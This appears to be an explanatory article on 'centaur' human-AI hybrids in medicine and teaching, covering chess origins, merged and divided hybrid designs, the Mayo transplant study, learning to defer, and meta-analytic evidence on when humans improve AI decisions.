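# Centaur doctors and centaur teachers: human-AI hybrids and the rule that a person makes the final decision

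## How a chess term came to describe doctors and teachers

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a centaur is a human and an algorithm that make a decision together. The word comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth and reached AI through chess, where players began competing with computer assistance in the late 1990s. In medicine and education, it usually describes an ideal in which the machine analyses, the professional judges, and the professional keeps the final decision wherever a mistake could do serious harm. This last condition, the final-decision rule, requires a qualified person to make or confirm each consequential decision.

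Two invented but ordinary cases illustrate the arrangement. A radiologist is reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A program has drawn a box around one patch of tissue and scored it 0.8, on a scale where 1 means near-certain cancer. She compares the patch with the patient's scan from two years ago, sees no change, and clears the patient. In the second case, a teacher has thirty history essays to mark. A program has compared each essay with the marking scheme and given one of them a suggested mark of 62 out of 100. He reads the essay, finds a good argument that the marking scheme doesn't cover, and enters 68.

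Both departed from the machine's output, though they could have accepted it with a click. Much of the dispute about centaurs concerns that kind of acceptance, which looks the same in the records whether the professional thought hard about the score or never looked at it.

### Kasparov's experiment

In 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. As Kasparov recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he had noticed that computers are strong in chess where people are weak, and vice versa, and he wondered how the two would play as partners. He tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. The program checked the consequences of every move its user was considering,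 so both men could spend their time on strategy instead of worrying about tactical blunders.

A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers on both sides, they drew 3–3. Kasparov says the computer cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games prove little, but if he is right, working with a computer helped Topalov more because he was weaker at calculation.

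The more famous result came in 2005, when the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of humans and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters with better equipment. Kasparov attributed their victory to their skill in directing the computers to look very deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process outperformed a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

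People often quote Kasparov's sentence, but they rely on it for more than one tournament can show. Nobody had the same amateurs play again with a worse method, so "process" is Kasparov's name for whatever the winners did better. His reading of the event is plausible but untested.

The 2005 result is also old. Kasparov wrote that contests between humans and computers lost their interest after 2004, because the machines had become too strong, and that by 2010 a $50 program could crush most grandmasters. Engines have improved a great deal since. A person who overrules one today is probably more likely to make a move worse than better. If a human partner still contributes anything, it is probably by doing what the amateurs did, which was to choose which positions to examine, with which engine, and for how long. The 2005 tournament can't settle whether even that still helps. It does suggest that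 a human partner's value depends on the gap in strength between the human and the engine, which kept growing in chess.

Kasparov called his format "Advanced Chess" and did not use the word "centaur" in the essay. Later writers applied that term to the kind of play he had started.

### Into hospitals and schools

The word "centaur" moved from chess to the American military before it reached medicine. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) mentions Robert O. Work, deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, who argued for "centaur" weapons systems that would combine the power of AI with human abilities and require human control. So the word was already linked to a rule about control outside medicine.

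In 2017 Ian Goldstein, Julie Lawrence and Adam Miner, of Stanford University's Clinical Excellence Research Center, brought the term to cancer treatment with a "centaur care model" in the journal *JAMA Oncology*. An objection soon followed, and in April 2018 the journal printed their reply, *Human-Machine Collaboration* (2018). The question in its full title is whether such collaboration is "a new form of paternalism", which in medicine means deciding for patients instead of with them. The question is fair for any centaur doctor, because descriptions of the doctor-AI pair usually leave out the patient.

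In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues cite that 2017 article and quote Kasparov's sentence to explain why they call their own system a centaur. They worked with the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict which transplant patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Kasparov's sentence fits their system rather loosely, because his amateurs directed their computers move by move, whereas the Mayo doctors estimated risk without seeing the algorithm's estimates, and a statistical model then used the doctors' estimates as data.

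Saghafian and Idan defend this stricter use of the word. They compare humans and algorithms to two businesses that can either form a partnership and remain separate or merge. They call only the merger a centaur. But their own examples are looser than their definition. One is a system that gives rehabilitation therapists a detailed analysis of a patient's condition, which sounds like a partnership. *How to More Closely Intertwine Clinicians and Their Algorithms in Patient Care*, from PC3I, a cancer-care centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses the same choice of designs. In it, a researcher named Parikh describes one trial that treats AI as an advanced support tool for the clinician, and a second possibility in which the algorithm uses human inputs to revise its predictions.

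"Centaur" covers both designs, so two narrower terms are useful. A merged hybrid is a model that takes human judgements as data and gives a single output. In a divided hybrid, the person and the machine do separate parts of the work, and the person usually decides last. The radiologist and the history teacher work in divided hybrids, where the final-decision rule fits most naturally. In a merged hybrid, the output already includes the doctor's judgement, but someone still has to decide how to act on it.

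The word reached teaching later and for a different reason. In *I can almost recognize its voice*, Fassbender (2024) studied two English teachers in the American Mountain West who had begun to use ChatGPT, and called them "teacher-centaurs" or "centaur-teachers". He borrowed the idea from a 2018 work by Case, which he places in AI engineering. He rejected the more obvious term "cyborg", familiar to scholars from Donna Haraway's writing on hybrids of machine and organism, because a cyborg's implants suggest superhuman precision, while language models are imprecise and invent citations. In his version of the centaur, the horse gives the rider speed and stamina.

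This is a claim about labour, because Fassbender wanted to know what happens to teachers' work and working hours when they hand over some of their tasks. He meant the study to provide empirical support for his theoretical work on teacher-centaurs, which was still under review. In *Of teachers and centaurs* (2025), his theoretical paper on the subject, he examines three AI platforms for education, finds that they are designed to make the teaching workforce more productive, and tries to imagine alternatives to that aim. Dean and colleagues, by contrast, want more accurate predictions. A hybrid could be more productive without being more accurate, or the reverse, so evidence that teachers finish earlier doesn't show whether their marks are right. The word has since spread to students. *Generativism* (2026), a paper on learning theory, uses centaur models to describe them as active contributors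 whose thinking shapes what the system does.

### Cyborgs, self-automators and reverse centaurs

Management research uses "centaur" more narrowly, for one of several styles of work. The main source is an experiment with 244 junior staff of the Boston Consulting Group, which Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*. Each consultant received interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company, and had to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one for investment. They could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers recorded the consultants' exchanges with the tool and sorted the consultants by how they had used it.

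Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, separate the resulting types by asking who chose what needed doing and who chose how to do it. (Rounding takes the shares to 101%.)

| Type | Share of consultants | Who chose what to do | Who chose how | Skill gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | The consultant | In large part the AI | Working with AI |
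| Centaur | 14% | The consultant | The consultant | Knowledge of the subject |
| Self-automator | 27% | The AI | The AI | Neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked the tool how to calculate a market's growth rate, then used the formula it gave to do the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs argued with the tool at every stage. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them handed in the output unchanged. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the team chose the name "self-automators" as a warning, because people who work this way may over time bring about their own automation.

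Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own answer, as a careful user is supposed to, and then accepted a wrong answer because the AI defended it confidently. Asking doctors to question the system more may therefore not be enough to prevent mistakes.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the ranking, however. The consultants picked their own style, so the centaurs may simply have been better analysts, and there were only about 34 of them (14% of 244). The task matters too. The centaur and cyborg labels go back to an earlier paper on Boston Consulting Group staff, which circulated from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). That paper used the same kind of brand problem, designed so that GPT-4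 would get it wrong. Consultants without AI were right about 84.5% of the time, against 60% and 70% in the two groups that had it. People who rely on AI least will tend to look better on a problem designed to make it fail, but that doesn't show how they would do on problems it usually gets right.

The finding has spread to medical training regardless. OnlineMedEd's *Cyborg, Centaur, or Self-Automator*, a post by a company that sells courses to medical students, calls the experiment "cross-industry" research, although every participant worked for a single consulting firm. It also reports that a 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* presented cyborg and centaur as the two poles of AI use for doctors in training. The post sensibly suggests asking trainees to put the AI aside and explain their reasoning. A centaur can work out the diagnosis again from the patient's symptoms, while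 a self-automator tends to repeat the AI's output.

All these labels describe how a person chooses to work. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a worker who has no such choice, and whose job is to serve or check a machine that sets the pace and content of the work. Suppose the radiologist's hospital buys the program and then doubles the number of scans she must read in a day. She still sees the box and the score, and she still signs, but now she has to match a machine's speed without letting her attention drop, and she is blamed when she misses one of its errors. Doctorow compares such a worker to a car's crumple zone, the part that takes the damage in a crash.

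The centaur and the reverse centaur look identical on an organisation chart. In both, a qualified person confirms the machine's output, so both satisfy the final-decision rule as it is usually worded. They differ in the person's time, workload and freedom to disagree, which the usual wording does not cover.

### Errors, scores and stakes

A decision support system gives its output to a person, who then decides the case. An autonomous system acts on a case without a person confirming it. The same program can be either, depending on how it is used. If the mammogram software marks suspicious patches for the radiologist, it is decision support. If the hospital lets it clear every low-scoring scan without a radiologist looking first, it is autonomous for those scans, even if a doctor reviews a sample of them each month.

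Suppose a program scores five patients for a disease. The two who have it score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hospital sets the program to flag any score above 0.5. It then flags one healthy patient (0.6), a false positive, and misses one sick patient (0.4), a false negative. A threshold of 0.35 would catch both sick patients but still flag the healthy one, while a threshold of 0.7 would no longer flag the healthy patient but would miss the sick one again. In a school that uses software to detect cheating, a false positive is an honest student who is accused.

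The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the program ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Pairing each of the two sick patients with each of the three healthy ones gives six pairs. The sick patient at 0.9 outranks all three healthy patients, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the program ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%. The AUC is the same at all three thresholds above, so even a high AUC can't show where to set the threshold or which kind of error does more harm.

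How common the disease is matters as well. If ten people in 1,000 have it, and a program flags nine of them along with 5% of the 990 healthy people, the doctor faces about 59 flags, of which nine are correct. If she accepts them all, she will be wrong about five times in six, so she should overrule most of them.

A decision is "high-risk", in the ordinary sense, if a mistake could seriously harm someone; the law has its own definition. Deciding whether a patient has a tumour is high-risk, and so is marking an exam that determines a university place. Marking a practice quiz is not, even if the same program marks both the quiz and the exam.

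## Two ways to build a human-AI hybrid

Merged and divided hybrids use doctors' judgement at different times, which affects how much a doctor can do for a particular patient. In a merged hybrid, the doctors may have contributed their judgement years before that patient arrived.

### The merged hybrid

Saghafian and Idan build the merger from three parts. The first is a model that learns from patients' records and outcomes to predict what will happen to the next patient. The second is a model that learns from records and experts' judgements of them to predict what an expert would think. The third part combines the two and limits how much each can influence the result, because human judgement is sometimes wrong and the combination should rely on it only as far as it helps.

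They argue that this differs from "human in the loop" methods, a broad label for systems that involve people somewhere. In most of those methods, the person is a "service provider" for the model. A radiologist might label a thousand scans to give the model correct answers to learn from, or pick out easy scans for it to train on first. In a merged hybrid, her opinion is an input to the model rather than the correct answer. If she thinks a patient has a 30% chance of coming back to hospital, the model uses that estimate alongside the patient's age and blood tests, and learns from past outcomes how much weight to give such estimates. Saghafian and Idan also exclude systems in which the person and the machine take different cases, because the person's judgement then never affects what the model learns.

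Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and Saghafian and Idan also count language models trained this way, such as GPT-4, as centaurs. By this definition, a doctor who consults GPT-4 would form a divided hybrid with a model that is already a merged hybrid. Saghafian and Idan accept that merging can make a model worse, since a model that copies human preferences may copy human biases too.

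In its simplest form, the merged hybrid is a function q(x, l(x)). Here x is the patient's record, l(x) is a prediction of what an expert would say about that record, and q is a model that takes both and gives one number. The hybrid uses a prediction because using real estimates would require a doctor to assess every patient in the training data and every new patient, which Saghafian and Idan consider impractical in most settings. A small survey is enough to predict the estimates, but then no doctor's view of the new patient enters the score.

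### The transplant study

Dean and colleagues built such a model from the records of 1,537 patients who received a kidney, liver or heart at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between September 2015 and December 2018. Of these, 23% were back in hospital within 30 days. The team trained several kinds of algorithm on three quarters of the records and tested them on the rest. The best one, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, had an AUC of 84.0%. It did far better on liver patients (97.5%) than on heart patients (66.8%), of whom there were only 136.

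The team then surveyed 38 experts, about two thirds of them doctors and the rest advanced practice providers, such as specialist nurses. Each expert saw up to five patient records, containing exactly the information the algorithm had, and estimated the chance of readmission in bands of ten percentage points. The survey produced 125 estimates for 83 patients. The team then looked for a formula to reproduce the estimates, and a simple weighted sum worked best. It uses six facts: the patient's age, body mass index, average blood sugar over the last 24 hours, longer-term blood sugar, history of type 2 diabetes, and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

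For a 56-year-old without diabetes who has typical values for the other measures, the formula gives a readmission risk of about 21%. A history of diabetes adds 1.6 percentage points, and ten more years of age add 2.3. This formula is l(x), the "expert" in the merged hybrid.

On its own, the formula has an AUC of 57.1%, not much better than guessing. But when the team retrained the algorithm with the formula's output as an extra column of data, the algorithm's AUC rose from 84.0% to 86.4%. The share of patients it classified correctly rose from 86.75% to 88.05%, or 13 more patients in every 1,000. Dean and colleagues conclude that even weak human judgement can improve a strong algorithm, as long as it differs from what the algorithm already does.

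### What the doctors' intuition adds

An obvious difficulty with this conclusion is that all six facts in the formula were already in the algorithm's data. Anyone with the patient's record can calculate l(x) by simple arithmetic, so l(x) adds no information about the patient to what the algorithm already had.

The paper's own mathematics makes the problem sharper. One of its theorems says how much the human estimate should reduce the prediction error. Leaving out the scaling terms, the gain depends on the average of

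(y − f(x)) × (l(x) − l̂(x)),

where y is what happened to the patient and f(x) is the algorithm's prediction, so the first bracket is the algorithm's error. In the second bracket, l̂(x) is the best reconstruction of the expert's estimate from the patient's record. The bracket therefore holds whatever the expert knows that the record doesn't contain. For a real doctor who has talked to the patient, that could be a lot. For a weighted sum of six entries in the record it is zero, because the record reconstructs it perfectly. The theorem assumes a regression, and in a regression a column that merely repeats a combination of other columns adds nothing.

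The AUC probably went up because decision trees split patients on one variable at a time, and need many splits to imitate a weighted sum. With only about 1,150 patients to learn from, the algorithm would do this badly, so a ready-made sum could help. In that case the doctors contributed a hint about which facts to add together. One way to test whether the hint was good would be to replace their weights with random ones, or with weights from a standard statistical method, and see whether the AUC rises just as much. Dean and colleagues report no such test.

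The paper instead cites the low correlation between the expert formula and the algorithm (0.015) as a sign that the two carry different information. But random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the algorithm, and the formula's correlation with the actual outcome is also very low, at 0.08. The gain is uncertain too, because the paper gives a confidence interval for the algorithm (83.0% to 85.0%) but none for the centaur, and only about 300 patients remain in the test data once the surveyed patients are removed.

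Saghafian and Idan, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, trust intuition only where people have long experience of a stable environment and get reliable feedback. The survey's respondents may not have met these conditions. About two thirds were endocrinologists, specialists in hormones and diabetes, who may seldom learn which transplant patients came back. Experts who reviewed the same patient also agreed very little on whether a history of diabetes was among the main reasons for their estimate.

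The respondents saw records, not patients, so the study is not evidence against doctors' intuition. When asked what else might matter, they named things like whether the patient takes the medication and the patient's social circumstances. Dean and colleagues list the absence of such unrecorded knowledge among the study's limits. A merged hybrid can use people's actual answers instead of a formula. *Editor's Pick*, from CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that combined language models' diagnoses with about 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, covering more than 2,000 written cases. The physicians' lists could contain something that the models had missed.

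### When the doctor has the last word

Dean and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what would happen once doctors saw the centaur's risk score. For each test patient they generated an artificial doctor and an artificial advanced practice provider, and calculated what each would conclude after seeing the centaur's score. The simulated doctors reached an AUC of 73.5%, against 55.4% without advice. The centaur alone reached 83.6% on these patients. (That is lower than the 86.4% given elsewhere in the paper, and the difference goes unexplained.)

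Taken at face value, the numbers are evidence against the final-decision rule. Advice makes the doctors much more accurate, but their final estimates are still about ten points less accurate than the centaur's. A hospital that buys a model because of its test results would get the lower accuracy, because it would use the doctor's estimate after advice.

The simulation leaves out the main thing that could justify an override, which is knowledge about the patient that is missing from the record. The artificial doctor is another weighted sum. A ten-point rise in the machine's score raises her estimate by about 2.5 points, whoever the patient is. The rest of her estimate comes from the same six facts and from her role and years of experience. She therefore has no good reason to depart from the score, and when she does, her estimate is worse than the score on average.

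It also rests on how experts responded to advice from the plain algorithm, not from the centaur. The team fitted the weights to the survey, in which the experts gave a first estimate, saw the plain algorithm's prediction, and then gave a second estimate. Saghafian and Idan write that doctors were more willing to consider advice from the centaur than from a pure algorithm, and cite the 2022 version of the same study. The latest version can't confirm this because it contains no responses to the centaur's advice.

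The survey answers are more informative because they come from real people. Dean and colleagues report the AUC of several groups before and after they received advice, and the algorithm's AUC on the same cases.

| Group | Without advice | With advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated doctors | 55.4% | 73.5% | 83.6% |
| Real doctors | 59.3% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| Transplant specialists | 64.8% | 87.7% | 73.9% |
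| Endocrinology specialists | 50.9% | 52.2% | 93.7% |

Real doctors gained about 5 points from advice, while simulated doctors gained 18. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but the simulation seems to overstate the benefit of advice. It represents each doctor as a formula that always gives the same answer to the same record, which real doctors don't do.

The transplant specialists were the exception. With advice they did better than the algorithm alone, as supporters of a human final decision would hope. On average they moved 54% of the way from their first estimate towards the algorithm's. The endocrinology group moved 26% and hardly improved, even though the algorithm was nearly always right about their cases. This is weak evidence, because the transplant group gave only 47 answers and only 24 answers in the whole survey concerned patients who did come back. Still, the loss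 from a human final decision seems to depend heavily on who makes it.

An accurate risk estimate is also useful only if it changes what doctors do. In 40% of cases, the surveyed experts said they would do nothing differently if they knew that a patient was at high risk. An earlier version of the study, which Orfanoudaki and colleagues released in December 2022, estimated that the average readmission rate could fall by 26.4%. The latest version instead calculates savings under assumed success rates of 25%, 50% and 75% for the treatments that doctors would add, which makes it clearer that the benefit has to come from those treatments.

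If a hospital let the centaur's score trigger a longer stay or an early check-up without anyone confirming it, the system would be autonomous, no matter how much of the doctors' judgement had gone into it. Similarly, suppose a school's model predicts which pupils will fail a course, based partly on what their teachers would probably forecast. If the school moves pupils to another class on the score alone, no teacher has made a decision about those pupils.

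### Second readers and triage

Divided hybrids use the person's own view of the case. The common designs differ in whether the person or the AI goes first, which cases reach a person, and when that person can still change the result. A hospital or school may well mix these designs. The examples below are invented.

With a machine as second reader, the person does the whole job first. A radiologist reads a mammogram and finds nothing. The program then checks the same image and flags a patch she did not report, and she looks again before signing. A teacher marks a set of essays, a program picks out three whose marks look too low for the marking scheme, and he rereads them. The machine can prompt a second look but can't make the decision, and the person can change anything until she signs off. This design mainly protects against things people overlook. It saves no time, and each false alarm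 adds work.

Triage reverses the order, with the machine sorting the cases before anyone looks at them. A program might move brain scans with signs of bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. She still reads every scan and can overrule the program, but a bleed that it missed will wait longer. Or the program might take low-risk scans off the list, so that nobody can correct a mistake on one of them at the time. Whoever chose the threshold for low risk has the most power over those scans, and may have chosen it months earlier without seeing any of the patients.

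Schools face the same choice. A program can sort homework so that the teacher sees the most confused pupils' work first but stays in charge of all of it. If the program also returns the "good" homework with automatic comments, he won't find out whether one of the pupils who wrote it copied a method without understanding it.

Saghafian and Idan call such arrangements "workload partitioning". Usually the machine handles most cases and people take the few that are hard or risky, which suits fields where experts' time is expensive and mistakes are hard to tolerate. In child protection, one of their examples, an algorithm can flag the cases most likely to end in a child's death so that experts review them. The danger is that it will fail to flag a child who is at risk. Researchers have also tested triage in breast screening, and those results are discussed with the evidence on routine care.

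### Learning to defer

In triage, a fixed rule, such as "anything the program scores above 0.3", can decide which cases go to a person. In learning to defer, the system learns which cases to pass to a person. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a paper on classifying clinical text, credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag combine a classifier, which predicts the answer, with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

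The obvious policy is to hand over every case about which the machine is unsure. It isn't the best one, because the expert may be even less sure. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets it out, is to hand over a case x when

P(the expert is right | x) ≥ P(the machine's most likely answer is right | x).

Suppose the program has 90% confidence that a scan is clear, and radiologists are right on 95% of scans like it. The rule sends that scan to the radiologist. On a second, blurred scan, the program's confidence is only 60%, but radiologists are right on 55% of such scans, so the rule leaves the decision to the program. A policy of handing over every scan below 80% confidence would do the opposite in both cases.

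This gives the fewest mistakes, but many patients would dislike it because they expect a doctor to look at a scan like the blurred one. The formula takes into account only who is less likely to make a mistake, and not how much harm the mistake could do, which is the basis of the final-decision rule. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) lets designers bring the two closer together by adding a penalty whenever the machine decides without the expert. A hospital could set the penalty for possible cancers so high that all of them go to a doctor, but it would be accepting some additional mistakes.

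Learning to defer has one clear advantage over the Mayo design, which is that its expert is a real person who may know more than the machine. The same 2022 paper gives the example of a chest X-ray, where the doctor may have the patient's medical records and the AI only the image. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* notes that such an expert can beat even the best possible image classifier. The system can learn to give her the cases where her extra information helps.

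It has to predict her accuracy, though, which is hard. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a model to predict whether a given expert will be right about a given case. Since the training data contain only one expert's answer per case, a single model learns from the whole team's answers and takes the expert's identity as an input. In a hospital, this would mean continually forecasting every doctor's mistakes, and the forecasts would go out of date as doctors gained experience or changed their habits.

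Handing over a case may also change how well the doctor does. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when told that a model had abstained than when they had no model. Perhaps they took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. If handing over a case does have this effect, a rejector trained on data from doctors working alone would overestimate their accuracy on the cases it gives them.

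There is also no good list of the cases a machine should hand over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models that can give a diagnosis, ask for more information or pass the case to a clinician. Because there is no clinically validated standard for when to pass a case on, the paper counts a deferral as making no decision rather than as a correct choice. It warns that needless deferrals could delay care and add to clinicians' work.

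A teaching version could mark short answers in a biology test and pass some to the teacher, such as unusual explanations that might be valid. The teacher has full control over the answers he receives but none over the rest, unless a pupil complains or he asks to see them.

### Approving a draft, or judging separately

When the machine writes a draft for approval, every case reaches a person. A program drafts the report on a chest X-ray, which the radiologist edits and signs, or comments for thirty end-of-term reports, which the teacher corrects before they go to parents. The radiologist and the teacher can change every word until they sign, so in principle this design fits the final-decision rule very well.

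In practice, a radiologist or teacher editing an AI's draft can correct only the mistakes they notice. A draft that leaves out a small fracture reads as smoothly as a complete one. To find the omission, the radiologist must study the X-ray as carefully as she would without a draft, so the draft saves her little more than typing. Similarly, a teacher may miss that a fluent, polite comment describes the wrong child. Drafts save time partly because people check less, and that also lets mistakes through.

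In the other design, the person and the machine judge separately, and their answers are then compared. For example, a dermatologist records a diagnosis for a mole before seeing the program's. If the two agree, the diagnosis stands, and if they don't, a second dermatologist decides. An exam board could have a teacher and a program mark each essay separately, and send the essay to another examiner if the marks differ by more than five. The Mayo survey used the first half of this procedure. Respondents submitted a first estimate, which they could not change, before they saw the algorithm's. This let Dean and colleagues measure the effect of the advice.

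The first teacher decides his own mark, but in a dispute the second examiner decides the result. If the teacher and the program make the same mistake, nobody looks again, so the design works best when their mistakes have different causes. It is also expensive, because a person has to judge every case in full, and trials are needed to show whether doctors do better when they commit to their own judgment first. But the design leaves two independent answers on file for every case, so when they differ, the exam board can go back later and find out which was right.

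## When a hybrid is more accurate than its parts

A hybrid achieves augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of a set of cases correctly, a program 85%, and the doctor with the program 80%. This hybrid achieves augmentation, because the program makes the doctor ten percentage points more accurate, but not synergy, because the program alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

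If a hospital may not let a program act alone, the alternative to the hybrid is the unaided doctor, so augmentation is a good enough reason to buy the program. But the claim that the doctor's final decision makes the diagnosis more accurate than the program's requires synergy. Many people in medicine have taken synergy for granted. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) refers to a "fundamental theorem of informatics", according to which a human and a computer together outperform either alone. It isn't a mathematical theorem, and simple arithmetic shows how it can fail.

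### How many errors the human must rescue

Take the usual divided hybrid, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is right, and s the chance that the person ends up right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the team is then

a·r + (1 − a)·s.

Someone who accepts every answer has r = 1 and s = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. Overrides can rescue some of the AI's errors, which raises s, but they also spoil some of its correct answers, which lowers r. The team beats the AI if it rescues more cases than it spoils:

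(1 − a)·s > a(1 − r), or s > a(1 − r) / (1 − a).

Suppose a doctor ends up right in 95% of the cases that the AI gets right, so r = 0.95. For every 1,000 patients, the condition works out as follows.

| AI accuracy | Correct answers the doctor spoils | AI errors available to rescue | Share she must rescue to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| 96% | 48 | 40 | Impossible (120%) |

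The doctor is equally careful in all three rows. As the AI improves, she has more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to rescue. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 95.2%, the hybrid is less accurate than the AI alone even if she rescues every error. That limit depends on r. If she spoiled only 1% of the correct answers of an AI that is 96% accurate, she would break even by rescuing 24% of its errors.

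A doctor's unaided accuracy does not determine whether she improves on the AI. She can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve on it if she corrects some of its errors and leaves its other answers unchanged. But even a doctor who is as accurate as the AI adds nothing if both fail on the same patients.

There is good evidence that doctors and language models often fail on different patients. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study by Zöller and colleagues that pooled diagnoses from both and found that physicians often knew the diagnosis when the AI failed. Adding a single model to a group of physicians, or a single physician to a group of models, substantially improved the result. A formula combined the answers in that study, but in a hospital that follows the final-decision rule, the doctor has to work out for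 herself whether her answer or the model's is right, which is much harder than having an answer that differs from the model's.

### Extra information and unequal harm

The condition is easier to meet when the person has information the AI lacks. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of its 100 errors happen because the record is incomplete. For instance, nobody has recorded that a patient stopped taking her tablets. If the doctor learns the missing fact and reaches the right answer in 50 of those 60 cases, she has corrected half of the AI's errors, which is more than the 45% she needs. A teacher who knows that a pupil's poor term followed a death in the family has the same kind of advantage over a program that predicts exam results from past marks.

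Whoever has the information has this advantage, so the doctor would lose most of the advantage if the program could ask the patient about her tablets. If an experiment gives the doctor and the program the same written file, the doctor can do better than the program only by reasoning better from it.

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. Suppose that each AI error the doctor rescues would have done four times as much harm, on average, as each correct answer she spoils. The share she must rescue is then a quarter of the figure in the table. With an AI that is 96% accurate, she spoils 48 answers and needs to rescue only 12 of the 40 errors to prevent as much harm as she causes. The hybrid would then be right 92.4% of the time, compared with 96% for the AI alone, and if she rescued any more errors it would be the safer choice.

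*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth including a person who prevents rare but very serious errors. But if the correct answers that the doctor overturns are mostly cancers the program had found, a hybrid could match the AI's accuracy and still do more harm. A hospital would have to measure which errors its doctors catch and which they introduce, because overall accuracy doesn't show this.

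### What 106 experiments found

The same paper is the largest test of whether hybrids achieve synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers and gave 370 separate results, or effect sizes. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores. On this scale, called Hedges' g, researchers usually consider 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

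| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Hybrid against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Hybrid against the better partner | −0.23 |
| Same, where the human was the better partner | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 |

So the average hybrid showed augmentation but not synergy. The last two rows matter most for doctors and teachers. Hybrids did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the condition above applies to nearly all of them.

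In one study, the hybrid was more accurate than both the person and the AI on one task but not on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the hybrid 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the hybrid 90%. Out of every 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong and the hybrid ten, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors per hundred than they corrected.

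Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That may be right, but they could also achieve synergy without any special talent for judging the AI. People who can identify 81% of the birds can correct many more of the AI's mistakes than people who are barely better than guessing.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the hybrid did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the hybrid did better on average (+0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Diagnosing and marking are mostly decisions, while writing a letter to a patient or a comment on an essay is closer to creation, so a teacher who drafts good feedback with AI may not mark better with it.

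The results behind these averages varied far more than chance would produce, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with humans alone, so +0.64 is probably too high, but they found no such signs in the comparison with the better partner. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

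### Practice with feedback

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. A typical participant did one session of about 30 cases, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct, which made it hard to learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

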